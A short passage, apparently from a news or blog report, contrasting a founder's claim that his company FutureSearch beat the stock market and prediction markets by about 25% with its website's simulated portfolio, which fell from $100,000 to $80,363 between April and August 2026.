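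Another founder told Alexander that his company, which Alexander identifies as FutureSearch, was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. FutureSearch's website shows a simulated prediction-market portfolio that fell from $100,000 on 24 April 2026 to $80,363 by 11 August, despite winning 24 of its 45 settled bets.
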